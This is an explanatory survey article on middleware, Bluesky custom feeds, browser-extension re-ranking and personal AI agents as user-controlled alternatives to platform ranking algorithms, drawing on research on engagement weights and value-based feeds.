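# User-controlled middleware and personal agents as a check on platform ranking algorithms

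## Platform ranking and the proposal to let users replace it

A ranking algorithm is software that scores the posts, products or search results available to a user and selects which ones to show and in what order. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, X and Amazon all use ranking algorithms. The company that owns the platform writes and tunes the software, and users mostly accept its ranking. Since about 2019, a number of technologists and political scientists have argued that users should choose their own ranking software and get it from someone other than the platform. They usually call this software middleware. It sits between the user and the platform and ranks, filters or labels content. A newer option for the same role is the personal agent, an AI system that plans and acts online on one person's instructions.

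### How a feed is made

Platforms keep many details of their ranking secret, but the general design is known. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced it together in *How Platform Recommenders Work* from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents, and found much the same sequence across platforms. Automated moderation filters first remove forbidden items. A fast, rough algorithm then cuts the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 candidates that might interest the user. For each candidate, machine-learning models trained on past behavior predict the user's measurable reactions, such as liking, commenting or sharing, which the industry calls engagement. The platform combines these predictions into one score, sorts by it, and usually adjusts the order a little so that the top posts aren't all about the same story.

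The score is, at its core, a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + … + other terms

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will react in that way if the platform shows the post. The probabilities come from models, and the company sets the weights, either by hand or by searching for the values that best raise an overall target, such as how many users come back. A weight can be negative, as for muting or reporting. Thorburn and colleagues stress that no real platform ranks on engagement alone, and the "other terms" they mention include penalties for probable ad farms and low-quality news.

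X now offers the most detailed public example. According to the description that X (2026) published with its code, the candidates are recent posts by accounts the user follows and posts from the rest of the site that a similarity search matches to the user's history. One large neural network then predicts the user's reactions to them. On 13 August 2026 the company added its working weights to the release, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of that code, reports that the system gathers a few thousand candidates, makes about sixty predictions for each, keeps 50 posts and shows 35. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and a report −234.

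These weights multiply the predicted chance of a reaction, not a count of past reactions, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. Reports are rare, and a tiny probability needs a big weight to have any effect. Platforms also change such weights often, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* after Twitter, as X was then called, released an earlier formula in 2023. He noted that no major platform had published one before. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* tracked the 2026 version from release to release. By December the like weight was 0.708, and the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72.

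This example of the formula applies four of the August weights to hypothetical probabilities for three posts from accounts that a user follows. It ignores the adjustments that come after the sum.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(copy link) | P(report) | Score | Feed order | User's own order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taunt aimed at the user's political side | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.373 | 1 | 3 |
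| Cat video | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.190 | 2 | 2 |
| Explainer on new local bus routes | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.180 | 3 | 1 |

The taunt ranks first because of replies, which contribute 0.40 to its score. Even if every prediction is accurate, and the user is eight times more likely to reply to the taunt than to either of the other posts, the user would still rank it last if asked. Cutting the reply weight from 5 to 1 lowers the taunt's score to 0.053 and moves it to last place. The explainer still ranks second, behind the cat video, because none of the four reactions measures how useful the user finds a post.

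### Why the platform's goal and the user's interest diverge

The commercial reason is advertising. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes companies tuning their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these measure the attention that the companies can sell. Satisfied users may well stay longer, engage more and return more often, so their interests and the companies' overlap a good deal. The interests conflict when people react strongly to things they would rather not have seen.

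In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed people tweets they wanted to see. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 American users, the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest from accounts the person followed. They then asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each of these. Users rated the algorithm's picks slightly higher than the latest tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political picks 0.18 standard deviations lower.

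A newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests a mechanism. It surveyed 715 American X users on 19 basic personal values and used a browser extension to collect their feeds in September and October 2024. Posts from followed accounts matched what users said they valued, while posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to clash with it. Epstein told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that the mismatch showed up in replies, because people argue with posts that offend them, and that the algorithm seemed to learn more from replies than from other interactions, although replies made up only 6.8% of the total. The study was observational, so this feedback loop is an inference. But X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely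 conceded it, saying that the ranking term for predicted replies had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, and that angry replies had brought them more of it. Bier added that increasing the reply term for friends' posts in July 2026 had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

If Bier's figure is right, a platform can close much of the gap by changing one number and reopen it the same way, and users have no say in either. This lack of control is a stronger argument for outside rankers than the claim that feeds are uniformly bad, which the evidence doesn't support.

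What users want instead is harder to define than the phrase "user interest" implies. When participants in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) chose which values should count in their feeds, the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement order, so engagement ranking seems to ignore their values rather than work against them. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) readily distinguished what draws engagement from what an ideal feed should prioritize. But they judged feeds as a whole, for instance by the balance of perspectives, which scoring each post separately can't capture. Ranking by stated preferences also has problems. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted users' tweets by their stated preferences, hostility fell, but mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared.

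A post's position affects whether people choose to read it, and they seem not to notice. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 participants screenshots of Reddit's page of popular posts, rotating the same ten posts through different positions, and asked them to pick one to three they would like to read. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of selection by about 40%. Only 27 participants named position as a reason for their choices. Rank did not change how relevant, trustworthy or well made a post seemed. The study used static pages of ten posts, so the size of the effect could be quite different in an endless live feed.

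### From protocols to middleware

The proposal to take ranking away from platforms grew out of two ideas that differ on what should happen to the platforms. In his 2019 essay "Protocols, Not Platforms", the technology writer Mike Masnick argued for social media built on open protocols, which are published technical rules that anyone's software may follow, as with email, so that no single company would own the feed. Others wanted to keep the big platforms but open them to outside curators. In one early version, Facebook would let users subscribe to a news feed curated by *The New York Times* or the Republican National Committee.

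The Stanford Working Group on Platform Scale, led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, brought the second approach to wide attention in 2020. By middleware it meant programs and services that would insert "an editorial layer" between consumers and the biggest platforms. The group was concerned more with the platforms' power than with the quality of feeds. It argued that a few unelected companies decide what most people see of politics, and that splitting those decisions among many competing providers would reduce each company's control. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), an article from the university's AI institute, Fukuyama acknowledged that some middleware would deliberately spread false news while some would filter it out. He accepted this because he wanted to reduce the platforms' power, not give someone else the power to remove false content from public debate. The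 examples went beyond social media to a filter that would limit product searches to goods that are eco-friendly or made in America. Few actual products existed. Fukuyama cited NewsGuard, a browser plugin that rated the credibility of more than 6,000 news sources, and acknowledged that there might be too little consumer demand.

Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) tried to turn the idea into a workable plan in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, which grew out of an April 2024 symposium held by the Foundation for American Innovation and the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. They took up questions the 2020 group had left open about what middleware should do, who would pay for it, and what policy should support it. By then the two lines of thought had begun to merge, since networks built on open protocols, such as Mastodon and Bluesky, already gave users some choice of outside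 filters or feeds. Hogg and colleagues concluded that middleware on the large closed platforms still depended on the owners' cooperation. They also set out the main objections to middleware, including social fragmentation, privacy and the lack of an obvious source of income.

Hogg and colleagues define middleware more narrowly than usual, as tools that users select themselves from several competing providers and can combine. Platforms have long hired outside vendors for jobs such as moderation, and people in the industry sometimes call those vendors' products middleware too. The platform can adjust or drop these products, and users may never learn that they exist. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *A Taxonomy of Middleware* defines the term more broadly, as any third-party product that uses a platform's data to offer something the platform doesn't offer by default. This includes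 dashboards for advertisers and an app called Reports+ that tells people who has blocked them. A tool from outside the platform can therefore still do harm, because serving one user can mean exposing another.

The same problem explains why curation and moderation need separate treatment. Curation selects and orders material for one reader, while moderation demotes or removes harmful material, which protects bystanders as well as the reader. Subscribing to a feed without sports is enough for a user who dislikes sports, but if the target of a harassment campaign installs a filter that hides the posts, everyone else still sees them, including any that give out a home address. Individual choice therefore suits curation much better than moderation, and Hogg and colleagues expect centralized platforms to keep removing illegal and violent content for everyone even where they allow middleware.

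Personal agents extend the idea from reordering a page to using the site. Hogg and colleagues mention them only in passing, as software to which their discussion might soon apply. As with middleware, someone other than the platform supplies software that looks at what is on offer and chooses on the user's behalf, but the user can hand over more to an agent. With middleware, a person still reads the feed and decides what to buy. An agent can read the feed and report back, compare results from different shops, or complete the purchase, so the platform's ranking reaches a machine instead of a person. The agent does not necessarily serve the user's interests better than the ranking algorithm it bypasses. Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar use the term "agent advocate" for a user-controlled agent with no competing duty to a platform.

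### Where user-side software can attach

How much any of this software can change depends on where it meets the ranking pipeline.

Middleware can connect to the platform's server through an API, the documented interface by which other programs request data or actions from a service. In principle, a platform could pass a middleware provider its whole candidate set and accept a new order in return. On a closed platform, this would give the provider the most content to rank, but it requires the platform's consent. Twitter once gave API access to Block Party, a tool for blocking and muting accounts in bulk, but later began charging for that access. Block Party then switched to a privacy product.

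An open protocol carries posts by public rules, so an outside provider can gather candidate posts as well as score them without asking the platform. This lets it replace the ranking pipeline from almost the beginning. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents MySky, an adjustable feed that Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta introduced in September 2026 for users of Bluesky, which runs on an open protocol.

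A browser extension can reorder, hide or label posts without an API or the platform's approval, but it can only work with posts the platform has already delivered. According to X's August figures, an extension working from a single delivery would have 35 posts to rearrange, out of the few thousand the platform considered. Milli and colleagues faced the same limit when they re-ranked about twenty tweets per person. They noted that their users might have welcomed civil posts from political opponents, but that the pool may have held few of them because engagement ranking had chosen half of it.

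Finally, an agent can operate the site as its user would, by searching, scrolling and clicking. It can look well past the first screen, run new searches and visit competing sites, so it is less limited than an extension to the page the platform delivers. However, the platform still ranks the results of each search, and the agent usually needs the user's login to see what the user would see.

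## Custom feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky is a social network for short posts, similar to Twitter, with more than 45 million registered users. Since May 2023, anyone has been able to publish a ranking rule, called a custom feed, that any user can subscribe to. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes this as the first large-scale case of third-party middleware for feeds and reports more than 100,000 custom feeds. Because Bluesky invites outside rankers, it shows what middleware can achieve when the platform isn't trying to stop it.

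### How a feed reaches the screen

Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, an open protocol that puts all public posts, likes and follows into a stream that anyone can read. A custom feed needs a server that reads this stream and keeps whatever its creator wants. The example in AT Protocol's *Write a Custom Feed*, a tutorial for developers, is a feed called "goblin-mode". Its server checks each new post for words such as "goblin", "wizard" and "chaos", and stores the identifiers of the latest 1,000 matches. When a user opens the feed:

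1. The app asks Bluesky's backend for the feed.
2. The backend looks up the address of the feed's server and asks it for posts. The user's key signs this request, so the server knows which account is asking and can tailor its answer.
3. The server returns a list of post identifiers in order. The tutorial's server sends 50 by default and 100 at most, with a marker so that the next request can continue from there.
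4. The backend fetches the text, pictures, author names and like counts for those identifiers, and the app displays them.

The server alone determines which posts go on the list, and it can draw from everything public on the network. According to Bluesky's developer guide, *Custom Feeds*, the server could return the same few posts every time or pass every post through a language model.

Bluesky's backend, however, handles both ends of the exchange. The feed's server doesn't learn from this exchange whether the user read, skipped or clicked a post. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues, 2024) identified the stream and the backend, both of which Bluesky controls, as the system's main choke points. Others may run their own streams and backends, but nearly 99% of users' data was still on Bluesky's servers in 2024.

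### Labelers

Custom feeds select posts, but Bluesky handles third-party moderation separately through labelers, which are services that attach short tags to posts and accounts. According to AT Protocol's *Labels*, a label consists of the tag itself (such as "spam" or "gore"), the item it applies to, the labeler that issued it and the time. Subscribers to a labeler choose whether the app hides posts with that tag, shows them behind a warning, or ignores the tag. Someone who subscribes to a labeler for spider pictures can therefore hide them without affecting what anyone else sees.

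Bluesky opened this system to outsiders in March 2024 but kept its own labeler mandatory. Users of the official app can switch off many of its labels, though the digital rights group EFF notes that they can't opt out of the defaults entirely. Outside labelers change only what their subscribers see. Only Bluesky's labeler can issue the takedown label, which removes a post for everyone. In five countries, Bluesky also applies a national labeler to comply with local law, and users there can't change its settings.

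*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) audited Bluesky's compulsory moderation layer using the public record of its labels from 2025. The researchers checked 1,000 labeled posts by hand and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, however, Bluesky had labeled only 22% of those they judged harmful. It usually labeled pornography within seconds, but the median delay for "rude" was 8.4 days. The 22% figure is rough because it depends on the researchers' own judgments, and people disagree about what counts as rude. Still, independent labelers seem to have plenty left to do.

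Balduf and colleagues counted 62 registered labelers on 1 May 2024, in the labeling system's first weeks, and only 36 of them had issued any labels. The busiest had applied 1.36 million labels to images that lacked a text description for blind users. Others marked screenshots, GIFs or spoilers for the game *Final Fantasy XIV*. Labels for hate speech or false news were rare.

The incentives to run a labeler are weak. People have to find a labeler and subscribe to it, and subscriptions are private, so its reach is hard to measure from outside. AT Protocol's *Labeling Services Microgrants* offered $10,000 in total and had stopped taking applications by 2025. A developer guide, *AT-Proto Label Services*, gives a limit of 50,000 labels a day for each outside labeler. Bluesky's own labeler averaged about that many in 2025, so the limit would not restrict most services, but it would prevent a labeler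 from tagging every post on the network.

Mastodon, an older network built on a different open protocol, gives much of the power a central company would hold to server administrators rather than to individual users. Volunteers and organizations run thousands of servers, and each server's administrators set its rules and choose which other servers to block. Users can add personal filters, but they can't publish custom feeds for others to adopt, as they can on Bluesky. Users who choose a server for hosting also get its moderation, and Bluesky argues that changing servers is harder on Mastodon than on its own network. It can also be hard to find out which servers a server blocks before joining it. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025) found that only 364 of the servers it examined, about a fifth, published their blocklists, and that larger communities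 were more likely to do so.

### How many people use custom feeds

In January 2026, Zhou and colleagues collected all the custom feeds they could reach and obtained usable data on 88,302 feeds by 41,955 creators. For each feed, they recorded who had liked it and up to 500 of its most recent posts.

| Likes on the feed | Number of feeds | Share of all feeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39,233 | 44.4% |
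| 1–10 | 37,801 | 42.8% |
| 11–100 | 9,908 | 11.2% |
| 101–1,000 | 1,239 | 1.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 121 | 0.1% |

Among the feeds with any likes, the median had 3 likes and the most popular had 50,757. About a quarter of all feeds returned no posts.

Zhou and colleagues report these likes as subscribers because the protocol doesn't reveal who has viewed a feed or pinned it to their home screen. Likes are a loose substitute, since someone can read a feed every day without liking it, or like it once and never go back. Graze's *Bluesky Custom Feeds*, the home page of a company that hosts feeds, advertises 12 million users across 6,500 feeds, while all the feeds in the study had 1.32 million likes between them. Graze doesn't define "users" and benefits from a big number, but the total audience is probably much larger than the likes suggest. The extreme concentration is harder to attribute to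 uncounted readers, who would have to be spread very unevenly for many of the 39,233 feeds with no likes to be popular.

The researchers also tried to measure whether subscribers were active. For each feed they calculated:

participation rate = (people who liked the feed and also liked or replied to one of its recent posts) ÷ (people who liked the feed)

By one measure, 78.8% of feeds had no active consumers. If that percentage covers all 88,302 feeds, as it appears to, more than half of the inactive feeds had no likes, and about 38% of the feeds with likes had at least one active consumer. The measure misses people who only read, but it also counts reactions from anywhere on Bluesky, so someone who liked a post in another feed can count as active in the feed being measured.

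So the 78.8% doesn't mean that nobody reads four out of five feeds. A feed with one reader isn't necessarily a failure either, because several creators the researchers interviewed built their first feeds for themselves and only later realized that other people could subscribe.

### What creators build

Zhou and colleagues also interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools, but no readers. They distinguish creators who provide a utility, by setting up a filter and leaving it alone, from creators who build a community, and they class 20 of the 24 as community builders. In the full dataset, though, 67.5% of feeds contained no recent post by their creator, which suggests that most creators are hands-off and that the interviews describe an unusually committed minority.

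Some community feeds do things that a platform's main feed rarely does. One art feed shows only posts by people with few followers. Readers of another feed can add a post by replying to it with a keyword. A board-game feed picks up posts by people who have never heard of the feed, and its regulars welcome them. Feed creators can also moderate more gently than they could on Twitter. One described removing a member's posts after a violation, discussing it with the member, and then letting them back in.

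Posts in feeds whose creators took part had a median of 11.9 interactions each, compared with 1.6 in other feeds. This is a correlation, and lively topics may attract both active creators and more replies.

Creators also value the choice of tools. The creator of one gaming feed moved it from SkyFeed, long the dominant tool, to Bluesky Feed Creator, where blocking a troublemaker in one feed blocks them in all of the creator's feeds. Three of the 24 creators wrote their own software because no tool could do what they wanted. One of them built a community feed that, by the creator's account, has had to serve a million people at once during major events.

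Most feeds are much simpler. All but one of the 24 creators relied on keyword matching, sometimes combined with a list of approved accounts. Zhou and colleagues couldn't classify the rules of the whole dataset because few feeds reveal them, but they cite earlier research that also found keyword feeds dominant. In their own data, only about 15% of feeds sort posts by anything other than time. A typical custom feed is therefore more like a saved search than a replacement for a ranking algorithm. It avoids the engagement formula but does little to pick out the best of the posts it finds.

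Keyword rules are also easy to exploit. Spammers add ten popular hashtags to an advertisement, and it appears in ten feeds. Many rules use regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. Some feed creators said they didn't fully understand their own expressions and avoided changing them.

A few companies and hobbyists supply the tools that nearly all creators of custom feeds use. Balduf and colleagues found that in 2024 SkyFeed hosted 86% of all custom feeds and the top three services hosted 96%. The market may have become less concentrated since then. Of the 21 interviewed creators who used a tool, ten used Graze and seven used SkyFeed, although interview volunteers are not a representative sample.

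### Personalized feeds and the data gap

In 2024, these tools mostly lacked personalization, which is what platform feeds do best. Balduf and colleagues found that personalized feeds made up only 0.09% of the total but were among the most popular. As Zhou and colleagues were finishing their paper, an independently run personalized feed called For You became the most-liked custom feed on Bluesky. Zhou and colleagues see this as a sign that even an open system ends up reproducing the centralized algorithms it was meant to replace. That seems too pessimistic, because users who want a personalized feed can now get one from someone other than the platform, which is what middleware was supposed to make possible.

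Independent developers started at a disadvantage. Bluesky's own Discover feed could use clicks and views, while outsiders saw only public actions such as likes. They could tell that someone had liked a post and had opened their feed at about the same time, but not whether the like came from the feed. Bluesky has recently begun to send outside developers this interaction data, and one creator of a personalized feed told Zhou and colleagues that it was the same fine-grained data that Discover uses. This has narrowed the gap for developers who can build prediction models, but it makes little difference to a creator who uses a keyword filter. Sharing the data also reduces users' privacy, since more strangers learn what each user reads, and one of the tool developers said they would rather nobody collected it.

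AT Protocol's *MySky*, by Jonathan Stray, describes an independent project that scores each post on both predicted engagement and how constructive it is. The two scores count equally unless the user changes the weights, and a panel explains why each post appeared. MySky had more than 60,000 daily users in September 2026. Running the system costs thousands of dollars a month because it has to analyze every post on the network as it arrives. The project therefore offers an API so that other developers can use its data and models instead of building their own. This makes personalized feeds much cheaper to create, but it could also create another service that most feeds depend on.

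Bluesky also keeps the advantage of being visible in the app. Seven of the 24 creators wanted more help with discovery. One complained that a new account still sees the same top feeds as two years ago, all in English and often about the United States. Another had sent thousands of messages to potential readers and called this unsustainable.

Readers have little protection if a creator misuses a feed, because they can unsubscribe only once they notice the change. To show the risk, one creator turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another pointed out that a creator could sell a feed without anyone knowing. Publishing a feed's rule would help readers check it, but would also show spammers which words to use. Zhou and colleagues suggest instead showing examples of posts that the feed includes and excludes.

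### Who pays

Custom feeds are mostly sustained by their creators' time and sometimes their money. The sole developer of one widely used tool told Zhou and colleagues that donations from about 150 people had once covered most of the server bills. Bluesky had given the developer a single grant of $1,000. When traffic surged around the US elections, donations no longer covered the costs.

Advertising has begun to bring in some income. Graze runs a marketplace where creators set a price for placing an advertisement in their feeds. One of the largest news feeds on Bluesky earned its creator an estimated $2,000 to $3,000 in a year from these advertisements, which made up about 2% of its posts. The creator approved each one, added a hashtag that readers could mute, and gave roughly half the money to other projects on the protocol. Bluesky Feed Creator charges for advanced features. It also inserts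 a notice promoting itself after every 100 posts, and creators can't remove the notice.

That is good money for a hobby but far less than a salary, and it went to one of the biggest feeds. Creators disagree about whether to take it. Some object to earning money from other people's artwork, while others think a few dollars from independent authors and artists is fair pay for their work. Competition also limits what a simple feed can earn. One creator observed that if a feed only matches hashtags, somebody will copy it without the advertisements. This competition protects readers but leaves most creators with no way to be paid for upkeep.

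### Attie, Bluesky's AI feed builder

Language models could reduce the work of making a feed. In March 2026 Bluesky presented Attie, an app in which users describe the posts they want and an AI system builds the feed. One sample request, quoted in Engadget's *Bluesky's next product is an AI assistant*, is for electronic music from people in the user's network. Attie launched by invitation only and runs on Anthropic's Claude, according to The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026). SkyFeed and Graze already let people make feeds without programming, so that article overstates the problem when it says that making one had required writing code. Upkeep is a bigger obstacle. Adam Wiggins, a Bluesky user who knew of both tools, had tried maintaining filters by hand and found that they take too much work as interests change.

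Attie has since moved beyond feeds. In July it gained a research mode for studying trends and communities on the network. Begeek's *Avec Attie, Bluesky veut aider les utilisateurs à comprendre le web social* (2026) linked this addition to Bluesky's slowing growth and search for revenue. *Bluesky's Attie AI Now Lets Anyone Build Games and Sites* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that by mid-October Attie could also build games, polls and small websites. As of September, it was still in beta and separate from the main Bluesky app.

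Attie has had a cool reception. Bluesky promoted the October version on X rather than to its own users, according to heise online's *Bluesky bohrt KI-Tool „Attie“ auf* (2026). In half baked's *thoughts on attie* (2026), a developer who likes both AI tools and the protocol complained that the interface had been poor since March and that parts of it didn't work at all. Attie also comes from the company that runs the network, so a feed built with it gives users more control over ranking but doesn't make them less dependent on Bluesky.

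## Re-ranking and searching a closed platform with the user's own software

Bluesky accepts lists of posts from outside servers. Facebook, X and Amazon don't, so anyone who wants a different ranking there has to start from what the platform sends to their device. A browser extension can rearrange those items before they appear (client-side re-ranking), and an agent can open further pages to find more.

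### How an extension intercepts a feed

A feed reaches the browser in batches. The page's code requests posts from the platform's server, receives a structured list and draws the posts on the screen. An extension can rearrange the posts after the page draws them, or change the list beforehand. In *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, a technical guide for researchers, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recommend changing the list when the aim is to alter a feed. The drawback is that the programmer must work out how the platform formats its data. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), an experiment on X, the extension pauses the page's request while a server scores the posts, then gives the page the altered list.

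Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to three platforms in a six-month trial around the 2024 US election, which found a small drop in partisan hostility. The 9,386 participants used a Chrome extension that worked as follows:

1. When the user opens Facebook, X or Reddit, the extension requests the first 30 to 50 items from the platform.
2. It sends their text to the researchers' server, along with any written descriptions of photos and videos.
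3. A ranking program on the server scores the items. Depending on the program, it can reorder them, remove some or add others.
4. The server returns the new list after a fixed 500 milliseconds, and the page displays it.

The experiment used a fixed delay so that participants with unaltered feeds waited just as long as the others, and slower loading couldn't explain any difference between the groups. The total wait was usually one to two seconds, because the extension first had to collect the posts. Facebook returns posts only five at a time, so the extension fetched ten first and another 35 in the background. A post in the second batch could not move up into the first.

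The extension left ads in place. It also didn't move uncaptioned photos and videos, because the ranking programs had no text to score.

Speed matters because people give up on slow pages. Piccardi and colleagues cite research in which users' attitudes worsened after about four seconds of waiting, and many left or switched tasks after about ten. Their experiment on X added about three seconds to the first load, and only 24 of 1,256 participants mentioned it. Later batches usually load in the background while the user reads, so such a delay is noticeable only once per visit.

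Scoring posts before a user opens the feed also saves time. One of the five ranking programs that Stray and colleagues tested replaced political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. A large language model had already rated the replacements, so when a user opened the feed, a small, fast classifier only had to find the posts to replace. This works for material the operator has gathered in advance, but a program must still score the posts in a user's own feed when the user opens it.

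### Moving posts down, up and in

The extension can easily demote a post by holding it back and reinserting it, say, 100 places later, or by dropping it altogether, much as an ad blocker does. Promoting a particular kind of post is harder because the batch may not contain any. Piccardi and colleagues suggest fetching more of the feed by simulating scrolling, or inserting posts from another source.

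Inserted posts need working like and share buttons, so building them from scratch is impractical. Copying real posts from another person's feed avoids this problem but can expose something private. Several ranking programs in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge instead monitored public accounts that were likely to post suitable material. One of them, Add News, collected posts from 95 news outlets and picked those most similar to what the platform had recently shown each user. It limited these posts to 15% of what a user received in a day.

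This takes more than an extension, because someone also has to run a service that keeps collecting posts from each platform, and such services break. The Facebook collector for Add News stopped working around the end of October 2024, shortly before the election. Another program had no effect during about its first two weeks for people who used X through its old address, twitter.com.

The two simplest programs only reordered posts. They moved posts by an average of about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50. That is a large change for someone who reads only the first ten posts, but someone who scrolls through all 50 still sees the same posts as before.

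### Scoring posts by values the user picks

Alexandria, an extension for X, lets users choose the goals of the ranking, whereas researchers chose them in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (*Alexandria*, 2025) took 145 values from six published lists, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a survey of what Reddit communities care about. They dropped values that can't be judged from a single post, such as "Diversity of content", and merged those that usually occurred together, which left 78. These range from "Wisdom" and "Equality" to "Adding humor" and "Spam, reposts, bots". Users give each value they care about a weight between −1 and 1, with negative weights for things they want to see less of.

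The extension then collects about 70 posts by simulating scrolling. A language model rates each post on every value the user has selected, giving 0 if the value is absent, 1 if it is weakly present and 2 if it is strongly present. The post's score is the sum of these ratings, each multiplied by the user's weight:

value score = rating₁ × weight₁ + rating₂ × weight₂ + …

Kolluri and colleagues checked the model's ratings of 12 of the values against those of five people per post. It matched them 81.2% of the time on whether a value was present. Its ratings of strength were off by an average of 0.45 points, while individual raters differed from the average of the other four by 0.61. So the model seems about as good as a single human rater, though the size of the gap between raters suggests that people often disagree about what a post expresses.

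Alexandria takes five to ten seconds to re-rank a batch of posts, and it re-ranks again whenever the user scrolls for more or changes a weight. This is much slower than the Prosocial Ranking Challenge extension, and some people would probably leave because of the wait.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a similar system with 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which a model rates from 0 to 6. Both systems let the user's values determine the order. The platform's order still contains useful information, however, because it draws on predictions about what this user likes. The paper notes that engagement could simply be one more term in the sum. An extension receives the platform's order but generally not the scores behind it, so a post's position can stand in for its score:

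blended score = λ × position score + value score

Here the position score falls evenly from 1 for the platform's first post to 0 for its last, and λ sets how much the platform's order counts. The following example uses five invented posts, Alexandria's 0–2 ratings and λ = 1. The user gives knowledge a weight of 1, humor 0.5 and offensive content −1.

| Platform's order | Post | Knowledge | Humor | Offensive | Value score | Position score | Blended score | New order |
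|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taunt aimed at the user's political side | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1.5 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 5 |
| 2 | Cat video | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 3 | Friend's vacation photos | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 4 | Explainer on new local bus routes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 5 | Historian's joke about the old tram line | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 3 |

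The historian's joke moves ahead of the cat video when λ = 0, but at λ = 4 the cat video comes first and the taunt returns to third. The 19-value system used the platform's order only to break ties, because every post it received had already passed X's engagement ranking.

The vacation photos express none of the three chosen values, so they score zero and rank below any post with a message the user approves of. A user who mainly wants news of friends would need to add a value for that or raise λ.

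The first experiment with the 19-value system tested whether people could tell a re-ranked feed from X's own. Its 141 participants compared two unlabeled feeds made from their own X posts, one ranked by a value they held strongly and the other in X's order. They picked the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The figure was 89.7% for "caring" but 47.1% for "respect", which the study defined as avoiding upsetting or harming others, though "respect" had only 17 trials. In a second experiment, 250 participants set the weights themselves. Those who changed one weight recognized their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one. Changing still more weights made little further difference.

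These rates may be optimistic for a working extension. Each feed in the tests showed the best 20 posts from a pool of roughly 210 to 270, which takes seven to nine requests to X to fetch. An extension that fetches 35 or 70 posts has far fewer to choose from, so its feed would probably look more like X's.

Users may also set many more weights than those participants did. The 44 people whom Kolluri and colleagues gave the full library of 78 values used about half of them on average, so each score was a sum of dozens of uncertain ratings. In separate interviews, one user saw a lot of politics in the first re-ranked feed and had to work out which of the chosen values had caused it. Some participants in the wider study wanted values the library didn't cover, such as queerness or the accumulation of great wealth.

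### What the delivered posts leave out

The most serious limit on an extension that only reorders a feed is that it can rank only the posts the platform delivered, not the thousands in the platform's candidate set.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that 1 in 200 of the available posts is the kind a user most wants. If the platform delivers such posts as often as any others, the chance of finding at least one in a batch of n posts is:

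1 − (1 − 1/200)ⁿ

That gives a chance of 16% for a batch of 35 posts, 30% for 70 and 74% for 270. Fetching more of the feed raises the chance considerably, but the user has to wait while the extension does it. If the platform's ranking disfavors the posts the user wants, the chance is lower at every batch size.

Some evidence suggests that platforms' rankings favor certain values. In the feeds that X delivered to participants in the 19-value study, posts expressed personal values such as pleasure and novelty more than twice as strongly as social values such as caring and equality. A user who wants more posts about other people's welfare therefore has relatively few to re-rank.

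The same limit applies in shopping. *InstructAgent* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes iAgent, a program that stands between a user and a platform's recommendations. The user writes an instruction in ordinary language, and a language model combines it with the user's history and, if needed, information from outside tools to reorder the platform's list. Language models sometimes invent items or leave them out, so the program compares the new list with the original and tries again if the items don't match. This check cut such errors at least twentyfold.

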